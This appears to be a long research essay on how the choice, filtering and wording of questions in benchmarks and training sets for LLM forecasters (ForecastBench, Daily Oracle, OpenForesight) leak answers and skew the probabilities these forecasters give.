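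The benchmark has changed since then. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) described rounds of 250 questions from platforms and 250 from databases, a format still in use in August 2026. The platforms in July 2026 were Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Kalshi seems to have joined soon afterwards, since the DeepForecaster paper lists a Kalshi question about SpaceX launches in August among the benchmark's examples. The institute planned to update the database questions in autumn 2026. A newer count by topic is hard to find, so the table describes 2024 and may not match the current question bank.

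### Questions that get dropped

Researchers have a good reason to prefer popular questions. Manifold lets users write questions and bet play money on them, and many are like "Will I lift weights today?" In every month that Paleka and colleagues examined from July 2024 on, more than half of Manifold's resolved questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. Requiring a minimum number of forecasters removes most of the junk, but it also removes sensible questions that attracted few people. Questions with short deadlines are the most likely to be removed, because they have less time to attract forecasters.

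Similar filters are common in work on market questions. Karger's team picks actively traded questions because they tend to be better written. Afifi's team requires at least $5,000 of trading, and Levy (2025) took Polymarket's 512 highest-volume questions for *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Kalshi's COVID-19 questions averaged $8,000 in trading, so many would probably have fallen below a $5,000 minimum.

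Other questions drop out because they cannot resolve in time. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. It could not resolve to yes before 2026, but it could resolve to no as soon as she died, which happened in 2022. A dataset of questions resolved by 2025 could therefore include it only with the answer no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another were of this sort, with answers that can be inferred from the fact that the questions had already resolved.

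The proper fix is to keep a question only if it could have resolved to any of its possible answers by the time of collection. That removes the giveaway, but it also removes most questions about the distant future. The time limit is even shorter when developers want events from after a model's knowledge cutoff, since recent models have cutoffs close to their release dates. Afifi's agent never had to forecast more than 90 days ahead, and DeepForecaster's machine-written questions resolved within a week, so neither agent practiced judging whether a policy would work over ten years.

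Afifi and colleagues and Tao's team also drop questions with a market price below 10% or above 90%, since bettors have more or less settled them. The bettors' beliefs then influence which questions the predictor is trained on, though not the labels, and this can change its forecasts. Suppose a predictor that isn't given prices can't distinguish between 100 questions. The market correctly gives 80 of them a 2% chance and the other 20 a 30% chance. The best single forecast for all 100 is 7.6%, the average chance of a yes. After the filter removes the 80 questions priced at 2%, the best forecast becomes 30%. This predictor's forecasts for all 100 questions would then be about four times too high on average.

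ForecastBench has no such price band. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The market's Brier score was about 0.077 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.189 on Afifi's test questions and 0.215 on Tao's. Some of that difference comes from how long before resolution the prices were taken, but much of it probably comes from whether the researchers kept the easy questions.

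### How the mix changes a forecast

Take two kinds of question, with true probabilities a and b, and let w be the share of the first kind in training. If the predictor can tell them apart, it gives one forecast, p₁, to the first kind and another, p₂, to the second. Its average Brier score, beyond the part that no forecast can affect, is

w(p₁ − a)² + (1 − w)(p₂ − b)²

This is zero when p₁ = a and p₂ = b, whatever the weights, as long as both kinds appear. In a blind spot, w is 0, so the first term vanishes and any value of p₁ gives the same total.

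If the predictor cannot distinguish the two kinds of question, its best shared forecast is the weighted average wa + (1 − w)b. In the earlier example, with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, this average is 0.40 when the kinds are equally common and 0.24 when the 0.2 kind is nine times as common as the other.

The change from 0.40 to 0.24 improves the average score but makes the forecasts for the rarer kind much worse, which someone who looked only at the average would miss. The avoidable part of the average Brier score falls from 0.04 to 0.0144, but for the 0.6 kind alone it rises from 0.04 to about 0.13.

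A language model can easily tell a football question from one about vaccines, so whole topics will rarely get mixed up like this. It is more likely to miss finer distinctions, such as the difference between a regulator that usually meets its deadlines and one that usually misses them. The mix of questions affects how much learning these distinctions improves the model's score. In the example, learning to tell the two kinds apart would improve the average score by w(1 − w)(a − b)², which is 0.04 at equal weights, 0.0144 at nine to one and less than 0.002 at 99 to one. Training therefore puts little pressure on the predictor to learn what makes a rare kind of question different.

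It also gives the predictor few examples to learn from. Health makes up about 0.6% of the Polymarket questions in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. At that rate, a training set the size of Afifi's would have 13 health questions. With so few, the share of yes answers can easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low by chance.

Average Brier scores also weight some kinds of skill more than others. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows only these base rates has an expected score of 0.25 on the coin flips and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on the rare events.

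| Forecaster | Coin-flip questions | Rare events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Predicts every rare event perfectly | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Is somewhat better at coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Predicting the rare events perfectly improves the Brier score less than predicting the coin flips modestly better. If the rare events were bank failures or epidemics, most people would prefer the forecaster who predicted them, but the Brier score doesn't weight events by importance. The logarithmic score would reduce the imbalance a little. A coin flip leaves about 5.3 times as much room for improvement as a 5% event under the Brier score, and about 3.5 times as much under the logarithmic score.

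The price filters go further, because they would keep a 5% event with an accurate market price out of the training set. One of Kalshi's neglected COVID-19 questions asked whether cases in Germany would exceed 35,000 in late December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and resolved yes. A filter on its price then would have removed it, although a predictor might learn a lot from such a surprise.

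People also choose how much each kind of question counts in a test. ForecastBench gives equal total weight to its platform questions and its database questions. The superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had 57 resolved platform questions and 521 resolved database questions, so each platform question counted about nine times as much as each database question. The weights mattered a good deal in April 2026, when, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, a Google DeepMind model led the superforecasters on a leaderboard of database questions alone, while the superforecasters led every AI system on platform questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in which questions count. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically level with the superforecasters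 on the combined score.

### Neglect or preference

Bettors influence a predictor mostly by neglecting some topics. They would rather bet on football than on hospital admissions, so the predictor is trained on more football questions, but the matches still determine the answers. In January 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* raised the possibility that Polymarket and Kalshi lack the questions on which important disagreements depend. Good Judgment adds that no benchmark measures the work of deciding what to ask. These are serious complaints about usefulness, but neither implies that the predictor will tell people what they want to hear.

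Resolution criteria can make a label depend on human preferences. Kalshi runs weekly markets on which AI models are best and settles them by the rankings on Arena, a site where people vote, so the label is determined by a form of human approval. A predictor trained on these markets would learn to forecast which models people vote for. Its forecasts would answer the question as the criteria define it, but they could mislead a reader who takes "best" to mean most capable.

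How a site divides a subject into questions can also leave author cues. In the Kalshi sample from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 21% of election questions resolved yes, compared with 60% of questions about companies. We should expect low rates when a site lists a separate contract for each candidate, since a race with five candidates gives one yes and four nos. A predictor might learn that election questions usually resolve no, and then do badly when another author asks only about the favourites.

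Human beliefs most clearly influence a predictor when the market price itself is the label. Levy chose this label because single outcomes are a noisy guide to probabilities. To measure the effect of the noise, Levy trained a small model on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, and treated each answer as a probability. The model got about 75% right when the label was the true number. It got about 65% when the label was a random yes or no drawn with that probability, no better than a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly.

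Levy then trained small models to match Polymarket prices, and their forecasts were closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. But this test measures agreement with bettors rather than accuracy. Training on a price of 60% teaches the model to answer 60% whatever the true probability is, just as training on a human rater's belief would. Bettors have money at stake and their prices are usually good, so copying them may do little harm on busy markets. The predictor will still learn any mistake that bettors share, and the training includes no outcomes that would correct it.

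Showing a predictor the price as evidence is much safer, provided that outcomes still determine its reward. If fans bet too much on their own teams, a predictor trained on results can learn to discount those prices. However, it may also rely heavily on market prices. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market forecasts in its prompt. When Afifi's team let its agents see prices, all of their forecasts moved close to the market's and none reliably beat it, so the team withheld prices in training.

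To find out how much it matters who writes the questions, a researcher could train copies of one model on different writers' questions about the same events, score them all on outcomes, and test each copy on the other writers' questions. None of the forecasting studies described so far does this. The writers' questions would differ even if the events were identical. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) matched 21 questions written by AI agents to market contracts on the same events, and 19 had a different settling source or a different rule for postponements. The disputed rulings discussed later bear on how often such differences change the answer.

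Levy's thesis comes closest to a comparison, because it also trained models on the outcomes of Manifold and Metaculus questions. Those models ended up answering 50% to everything, but this failure can't be attributed to who wrote the questions. The two experiments also differed in their labels and sources of information, and Levy later wrote that a flaw in the training method had weakened the outcome-based results.

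## Questions written backwards from the news

People who write questions for prediction markets don't yet know the answers, but the markets supply a limited number of questions, and few on subjects that bettors ignore. A developer who needs more can have a language model use old news articles to write questions that someone could have asked before each story broke, then take the answers from the articles. This is inexpensive and works for any period with a news archive, but because the model writes the questions from articles that include the outcomes, the questions can reveal them.

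### From article to question

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) used this method to build Daily Oracle, a benchmark of 31,510 questions about events from 2020 to 2024.

1. For each day, their software picked six articles from mainstream American outlets, three at random and three from the day's most heavily covered stories.
2. A language model summarized each article, and articles without any new event dropped out.
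3. A stronger model wrote two yes-or-no questions and two four-choice questions about each remaining article, using its publication date as the resolution date. One yes-or-no question had to have the answer yes and the other the answer no.
4. The stronger model then made up three wrong answers for each four-choice question.
5. The weaker model gave each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, such as whether anyone could have known the answer before publication and whether the wording revealed later information. Questions needed at least 13 of the 14 points.

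Dai and colleagues wanted to test models, not train them, but a developer could use the same recipe to make training questions.

One question asks whether, in early November 2024, someone will find a body inside a trash can on the 20400 block of Omira Street in Detroit. A forecaster in October with no inside knowledge should have put this close to zero, since nothing distinguished that block or that week from others. For the same reason, nobody would have thought of the question without having read the story. Each added detail makes the event less likely in advance and the writer more likely to have known that it happened.

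Paleka and colleagues, who picked out the Detroit question, estimate that over 90% of the questions in Daily Oracle are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgment subjective. A question's wording can also reveal its answer when the answer is no. One question is whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush-money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen", an odd phrasing unless the writer already has Cohen in mind. Another question is where the second known US case of bird flu in a human will be found, which reveals that there will be a second case.

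The seven criteria were supposed to catch such leaks. Four people also rated 60 of the questions, and on whether anyone could have known the answer before publication, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict (their kappa was 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Kappa can be low because nearly every question passes, so this doesn't prove that the filter failed. But a filter that checks one question at a time can only catch revealing words. It can't catch what is revealed by the decision to write about one event and not another, because that decision doesn't appear in the text.

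Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors events that occurred and misses those that never happened and so never made the news. Paleka and colleagues describe another blind spot, using the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, people could sensibly have asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But few journalists write about a company that no longer exists, so a generator that works from the news will probably never produce that question.

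### What a classifier can guess without any news

Paleka and colleagues measured how much the questions alone reveal about their answers by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer them without any documents. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, so the training data could not have included the later questions' outcomes. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always answering yes would be right half the time.

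| Questions | Format | Chance | DeBERTa's accuracy | Equivalent share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle | Four choices | 25% | Up to 80% | 73% |
| Daily Oracle method, rebuilt with a newer model and better prompts | Four choices | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Manifold | Yes or no | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus | Yes or no | 50% | 55% | 10% |

The last column makes the two formats comparable by giving the share of answers someone would have to know to match DeBERTa's accuracy if they guessed the rest at random.

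Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in Dai and colleagues' tests, averaged 62% on the four-choice questions from 2024 when it had no news to read. The two tests did not use identical questions, but DeBERTa's score was most likely higher because it had trained on Daily Oracle and Claude had not. The right answer to each four-choice question came from a journalist's report, while a language model made up the wrong ones. Dai and colleagues suspect that the invented answers were less plausible.

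Some of DeBERTa's success may be legitimate, because a forecaster who sees only the question can still use base rates, such as how often proposed laws pass. This may explain part of the results on Metaculus and Manifold. The test also used only one source of questions at a time. It shows that a model can easily learn these patterns in training, but not how much a large predictor would rely on them when it also has news to read.

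### Why a question's existence is evidence

Take a kind of event that has a 1% chance of happening. Suppose that a generator writes a question about it with probability 0.5 if it happened, because it made the news, and 0.002 if it didn't. Out of 100,000 such events, 1,000 happen and lead to 500 questions. The other 99,000 lead to 198. So 500 of the 698 questions resolve yes, or about 72%. In the form of Bayes' rule:

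P(happened | asked) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.002) ≈ 0.72

A predictor trained on these questions does best by answering 0.72, which gives it an average Brier penalty of about 0.20. If it answered 0.01, the event's ordinary probability, the penalty would be 0.70. The scoring rule is working as it should, because the predictor's input includes a question that somebody chose to write.

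If someone who doesn't know the outcome asks the same question, and would have been equally likely to ask it either way, the right answer is 1%. A predictor that still answers 72% has an average penalty of about 0.51, compared with 0.01 for an answer of 1%. Many real askers fall between these two cases. If someone has heard a rumor and is five times as likely to ask when the event is going to happen as when it isn't, the right answer is about 5%. The best forecast therefore depends on who is asking and what they know, which a predictor that sees only the text has to estimate.

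Style and subject can help a predictor guess a question's source, and sources differ widely in their share of yes answers. In a sample of ForecastBench questions described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), 11% of those from Polymarket resolved yes, compared with 15% from Metaculus and 18% from Manifold. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* presents two sets of questions for forecasts made in March 2026. Of the 300 from Polymarket, 22% resolved yes, compared with 63% of the 232 written by AI agents. If a predictor learned from the agents' questions only to answer 0.63 every time, its average squared error on the Polymarket questions would be about 0.34, twice that of always answering 0.22.

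### When the resolution date gives the answer away

Even questions that people wrote in advance can leak their answers during backtesting, which means testing a forecaster on past events while withholding what people learned later. The question about Queen Elizabeth's 100th birthday leaked its answer because it could have resolved by 2025 in only one way. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage and estimate that it affects at least 3.8% of questions in one dataset and 10% in another. The first dataset contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, and it could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes.

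Suppose many questions each ask whether a different event will happen within ten years, and each event has a 5% chance of happening each year. About 40% of the questions will eventually resolve yes. After one year, though, only the 5% whose events have already happened will have resolved, so a developer who collects resolved questions then will get only yes answers. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) calls a related distortion "surprisingly early bias" and excludes 35 events to avoid it.

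If a few percent of the questions are leaky, the predictor's average score won't change much. But leaky questions are concentrated among those with distant deadlines, and a collection of recently resolved questions has few others with distant deadlines. The predictor could therefore learn that wars and breakthroughs nearly always happen when the deadline is distant. The order of training questions also matters, because a predictor that has learned who won an election can easily answer a question about the winning party's primary.

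In logical leakage, the cue comes from the choice of which questions to keep, and the person who wrote the question may not have known the outcome. Hindcast, another set of past Polymarket questions, has a more worrying version of this problem. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, it keeps only markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that went on to win. A predictor trained on that set would learn to trust Reddit far too much, even though every label was correct.

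### Reading the author and pleasing the author

Like a sycophantic predictor, one that uses clues about a question's author bases part of its answer on the person asking instead of the event, and training rewards both for this. Either might also give different probabilities to two people who ask about the same thing in different ways.

Raters may prefer agreement to the truth, so sycophancy can be rewarded even when the user is wrong. In outcome-based training, using a cue improves the score only to the extent that the cue predicts the outcome. The 72% in the example is the right answer for the training questions.

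That makes reading the author harder to detect. A developer can find sycophancy by comparing a model's agreeable answers with the facts. But if the test questions come from the same generator as the training questions, reading the author will look like forecasting skill. The problem would appear only when other people start asking questions, and it could then look a lot like sycophancy. For example, a worried employee might ask whether a particular supplier will go bankrupt in March over a particular loan. If such detailed questions nearly always came from news reports in training, the predictor may give a high probability and seem to confirm the employee's fears.

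Question writers who don't know the answer may still have an opinion about it. If they mostly ask about things they expect to happen, and their expectations are better than chance, a proper score rewards a predictor for leaning toward those expectations. Human beliefs can then influence forecasts even though no one's opinion enters the reward. This does little harm while the writers' judgment stays as good as it was in training, but the predictor would lean just as far toward the expectations of new writers with worse judgment.

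### How wording changes language models' answers

Wording that carries no information can also change a model's answer. Several studies from 2026 show this, but most don't involve forecasts.

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models the same questions in many different ways, using material from law, medicine, finance and robotics. For example, a model might be asked whether someone's story about a small claim "is a courts question", and then be asked the negated version. Some models had good average accuracy yet almost never answered every version of a question correctly. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from sycophancy because the model is reasoning from an assumption built into the question rather than giving in to social pressure. This is similar to the difference between inferring something from an author's choices and trying to please the author, although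 the assumption in their tests was often misleading.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on simple deductions with words like "probably" and "might". Most models leaned toward yes or toward no regardless of the correct answer. The researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions with the answer yes and questions with the answer no, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine models scored above chance. These were tests of logic, but a fixed lean toward yes or no would also matter in a forecaster.

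Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on decisions such as whether to have a treatment. The prompts gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. Switching between the two changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases switched between yes and no. Because the prompts supplied the probabilities, the results apply to advice and not to forecasting.

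Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall within various ranges. They then calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions between the answers. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighboring ranges but 0.82 to the two combined. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, they also added irrelevant notes from the person asking. Most of the notes made the forecasts less coherent, including a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. In one of the most damaging notes, the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%.

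A plausible explanation is that the model moves every forecast toward the number it has just read. If it moves the probabilities of both an event and its opposite toward 70%, the two will add up to more than 100%. But Andrews and Sarkar measured coherence, not the direction of the change, so their result doesn't show that the model was agreeing with the asker. The result also comes from only one model and one subject.

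*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on events from the company's internal prediction market. The model gave the events an average probability of 0.25. When asked about the opposite of each event, it gave an average of about 0.60. The two averages should add up to 1, but they added up to about 0.85, which suggests that PaLM 2 tended to give too low a probability to whatever the question described.

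This habit improved PaLM 2's score because most questions on the market resolved no. Its Brier score was 0.122, better than the human traders' 0.133. When Pratt and colleagues gave equal weight to the events that happened and those that didn't, the traders did better, scoring 0.175 to PaLM 2's 0.196. PaLM 2 had not trained on these questions, but outcome-based training on a similar mixture would reward the same tendency to predict no.

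None of these experiments tested a forecaster trained on outcomes. In principle, such training should teach a predictor to ignore a remark about a phone battery if the training questions include similar remarks. If one generator writes every question in one style, the predictor gets no practice at ignoring irrelevant details outside that style. Where wording predicts the answer, as with "someone other than Michael Cohen", training will make the predictor more sensitive to that wording.

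### Pairing questions with opposite answers

Daily Oracle uses the most common remedy, which is to write one question whose answer is no for each question whose answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues make small changes to a question to produce a similar question with the opposite answer. Either method stops a predictor from scoring well by always answering yes.

Pairing doesn't restore the event's ordinary probability, however. If each news story leads to one true question and one altered question, a predictor that can't tell them apart learns to answer 50%, because half of the strangely specific claims in its training data came true. When someone with no inside knowledge asks about an event with a 1% chance, 50% is closer than 72% but still far too high.

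The right proportion of yes answers is also unclear. *SocietyBench* (2026) mixes events that happened with false variants in roughly equal numbers. On its scoring scale, six models averaged 76.1 on the false events and 60.3 on the true ones. *SocietyBench* notes that a different proportion would change how much this skepticism affects a model's overall score. Equal numbers are reasonable for a test, but a predictor trained on them learns a base rate that somebody chose for convenience.

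Questions can also be paired when the predictor answers them. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent when it considered an event and its opposite together, and almost fully coherent when it saw all 14 possible events at once. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecaster that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% at 0.40 and by at least 5% at 0.50. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong, which nobody could tell from either one alone. Such comparisons can expose the effects of wording before any outcome is known, but they can't expose author cues, because a predictor that gives the 1% event a 72% chance and its opposite 28% is perfectly coherent.

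Telling a model to disregard a cue is unlikely to be enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models trained on an outcome with models that don't know it. Instructions to ignore everything after a certain date closed only 48% of the gap between them. Developers can also rewrite revealing passages, as in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), but this doesn't change which events were chosen.

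### Writing questions before the answer is known

A more thorough remedy is to hide the outcome from the question writer. Turtel and colleagues' Future-as-Label method drafts questions from news that stops at a cutoff date. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) uses pre-registrations, the plans that researchers file before running a study. Claude Opus 5 proposed 14,103 questions about 39 papers from these plans and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, and neither received the finished papers. Fixed rules can also help. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* includes a question on whether British economic growth will exceed 0.6%, which was simply the previous quarter's first published figure.

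A language model that writes questions about a pre-registered study may remember the results if they appeared before its training ended, even if nobody shows it the paper. Telling models to forget what they know has worked poorly, which suggests that developers should use a question writer whose training ended before the event. Selection can also return through the choice of studies, because a set of questions about finished papers leaves out the studies that researchers abandoned.

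Question writers who don't know the outcome also have habits that can skew the answers. In the main question set of *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, agents writing questions about sport, culture, weather and geopolitics could search the open web, where outcomes were visible. For finance, economics, politics and technology, they saw only sources from before the forecast date. The published breakdown by subject implies that 38 of 61 questions resolved yes in the subjects with visible outcomes and 125 of 202 in the others, or 62% in both groups. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ and some of the questions come from Polymarket, but it gives no sign that hiding the outcomes lowered the share of yes answers.

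The share is probably high because the agents looked for scheduled and announced events. In technology, where 78% of questions resolved yes, many were about whether something would go ahead as planned. A predictor trained on these questions would learn that announced plans usually go ahead, which is true and useful, but it would do badly if it applied the same rate to a question about a launch that no company has announced.

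Writing questions blind doesn't prevent leaks in the evidence that a predictor reads. Tao and colleagues gave a Gemini model search results that had passed a date filter, and its Brier scores were 0.080 and 0.137 with two search providers, far better than the market's score without hindsight. A filter that is given the answer can also distort the evidence. One such system withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because it matched the outcome, even though the forecast was published two days before the announcement. The web filter in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* avoids this by judging each page's date without access to the question or its answer.

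## OpenForesight and its filters

Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and colleagues had a model write forecasting questions from finished news stories, then tried to filter out hints about the answers. The result was OpenForesight, a public collection of 52,183 training questions, which they described in December 2025 in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They used it to turn the open language model Qwen3-8B into a forecaster called OpenForecaster-8B. Software filtered the questions using rules that people wrote, and some of those rules reflect opinions about which questions are worth asking.

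OpenForesight's questions are open-ended. One question of this type asks who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The predictor has to give a name and the probability that it is right. Chandak and colleagues chose this format because a model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time with bad reasoning, and training would then reinforce that reasoning.

### From articles to questions

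The articles came from Common Crawl News, a free archive that keeps monthly snapshots of news sites. Chandak and colleagues took 248,321 English-language articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. Forbes supplied 44% of them, the Hindustan Times 32%, the Irish Times 12%, Deutsche Welle 9% and CNN 3%. Reuters and the Associated Press had blocked the archive from copying their articles, so publishers also influenced which events could become questions.

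The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions about each article, 744,963 in all. Each question came with a short background, resolution criteria and an answer of one to three words copied from the article. Five filters then removed 93% of the questions. Chandak and colleagues designed all five filters, and Meta's model Llama-4-Maverick applied the ones that needed judgment.

| Filter | Rule | Applied by | Removed | Left |
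|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The question looks forward, and the article settles it beyond dispute with one short answer | Llama-4-Maverick | 449,689 | 295,274 |
| Best question | Keep one question per article, preferring the one that matters to the most people | Llama-4-Maverick | 138,014 | 157,260 |
| Leaks | Rewrite passages that reveal the answer, then drop any question that still contains it | Llama-4-Maverick and a text search | 6,760 | 150,500 |
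| Answer type | Drop questions with numeric answers | Software | 88,221 | 62,279 |
| Date | Keep questions that resolve after 1 January 2024 | Software | 10,096 | 52,183 |

The validity filter seems to produce reliable labels. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, answered 95% of the final questions correctly when Chandak and colleagues gave it the source articles. But a question whose answer matches its article can still require no forecasting. One training question was which country would host the COP30 climate conference in November 2025. Its source article appeared no later than April 2025, so it could only have reported the planned host. The researchers later excluded such questions from their test set.

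The date filter is meant to exclude events covered in Qwen3's training data. Qwen3's developers have not published a knowledge cutoff, and the model gives inconsistent dates when asked, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Training on some questions from early 2024 may therefore reward memory instead of forecasting.

### Relevance, numbers and language

Chandak and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-v3 to write questions about whatever in the article had "maximal impact". They then had Llama-4-Maverick pick the valid question with the highest impact, taking into account how many people would find each outcome relevant or interesting. It picked the first of the three questions 43.6% of the time and the third 26.7% of the time. The researchers think the first question DeepSeek-v3 generated was often its best, but Llama-4-Maverick may also be biased toward the question listed first.

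This preference has a limited effect on subject matter, because the competing questions all come from one article whose subject a news editor has already chosen. It could affect the answers more, since a question that matters to many people will often have a famous person or a large country as its answer, and a predictor trained on such questions may learn to guess famous names. OpenForecaster-8B frequently picks the most prominent candidate. For example, it predicted that Chelsea would face Bayern Munich in the 2025 Club World Cup, but the opponent was Benfica. Favorites often win, though, and nobody has tested whether the relevance rule contributes to this tendency. Llama-4-Maverick's judgments of what matters to people may also reflect human approval in its own training, and the same concern applies to the FutureSearch system discussed next.

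The rule against numeric answers removed 59% of the questions that had survived the first three filters. This is surprising, since the instructions to both models already ruled out numeric answers, and Chandak and colleagues don't explain why so many got through. The rule makes grading easier. A judge can tell whether two names refer to the same person, but someone has to decide how close a number must be to count as correct. As a result, about 45% of the answers in OpenForesight are people's names and 20% are locations. (The published counts behind these shares imply a total of about 72,000 questions, so they may describe an earlier version of the dataset.)

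Questions about how many people will fall ill or how far prices will rise are therefore left out of training. For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) adapted the same pipeline to keep only numeric questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage and the death toll of an air crash. They asked 11 models for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The best model's ranges contained it 79.1% of the time and the worst model's 61.5%, and most models did worse on very large quantities. The results show that models can be badly overconfident on questions that OpenForesight excludes from both training and testing, but they don't show that the filter weakened OpenForecaster-8B, which was not one of the 11 models.

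Because OpenForesight is restricted to English, it also has no questions about events that only the Portuguese or Arabic press covers. The five outlets span several continents, but a business magazine and an Indian newspaper supply three quarters of the articles.

### Hints that survive the filters

More than 40% of the questions that reached the leak filter contained the answer, although the researchers had told DeepSeek-v3 to avoid this. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote or rejected about 90% of these questions, and a text search for the exact answer caught the rest. However, the researchers' instructions told Llama-4-Maverick to check only the background and resolution criteria and to leave the question's title unchanged. The text search would catch a title that contained the exact answer, but not one that only hinted at it.

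A question's background can also reveal the answer without naming it. One of the researchers' examples asks who will give Harvard one week to produce records about its exchange visitor program by 23 July 2025. The background states that the US Secretary of State periodically issues such directives to universities. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, because the news articles it had retrieved described her making a similar demand. After 800 training steps, it correctly answered Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, and explained that the background mentions the Secretary of State.

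Chandak and colleagues present this as an example of improvement, and the new answer scored better. But the model improved by relying more on what the question writer had revealed and less on the news. Neither the rewriting nor the text search had removed this author cue. One example can't show how common this is.

The Harvard question also reveals that somebody will give Harvard exactly one week. Nearly every question made this way reveals that some event will happen, because its answer comes from an article about an event that has happened. The predictor has to work out who or where, and seldom has to consider whether the event will happen.

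Suppose a government has a 5% chance of appointing a new finance minister by June, and one candidate has a 60% chance of getting the job if that happens. The candidate's overall chance is then 3%. But if every training question about a new minister came from a report of an actual appointment, the best answer in training would be 60%. Someone who later asks who the new finance minister will be, perhaps because of a baseless rumor, could get a forecast 20 times too high.

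To correct this, a developer would need questions whose right answer is that nobody got the job, and news articles rarely supply them.

### The reward and the accuracy bonus

OpenForecaster-8B's reward has two parts. One is a version of the Brier score for open-ended answers, where higher is better. If the predictor gives its answer a probability of p, it scores

1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

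One question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The correct answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with a probability of 0.85 and scored −0.72. After 400 steps, it gave the same answer with a probability of 0.6 and scored −0.36. After 800 steps, it was still wrong but scored −0.09, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3.

The other part is an accuracy bonus of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A bonus for being right might seem to encourage exaggeration, but it doesn't depend on the stated probability. Let q be the true probability that the chosen answer is right. The average total reward is

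q + 2pq − p² = q + q² − (p − q)²

As with the ordinary Brier score, only the last term contains p, so the predictor does best by stating the true probability. The other terms, q + q², are larger for more likely answers, so the predictor also does best by choosing the most likely answer it can find.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the adapted Brier score has both properties by itself. It equals the ordinary Brier penalty plus one accuracy bonus. Without any bonus, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and assigning it a probability of zero. The proof doesn't cover every proper scoring rule. With the same bonus added to the logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an absurd answer assigned a probability of zero would score 0.

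Chandak and colleagues added a second accuracy bonus to OpenForecaster-8B's reward because the adapted Brier score gives little reason to guess at hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of at most 0.01, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The second bonus raises the guess's maximum average to 0.11, and a model trained with it answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time. The researchers' choice of reward thus made the model guess more often without rewarding it for misstating its confidence.

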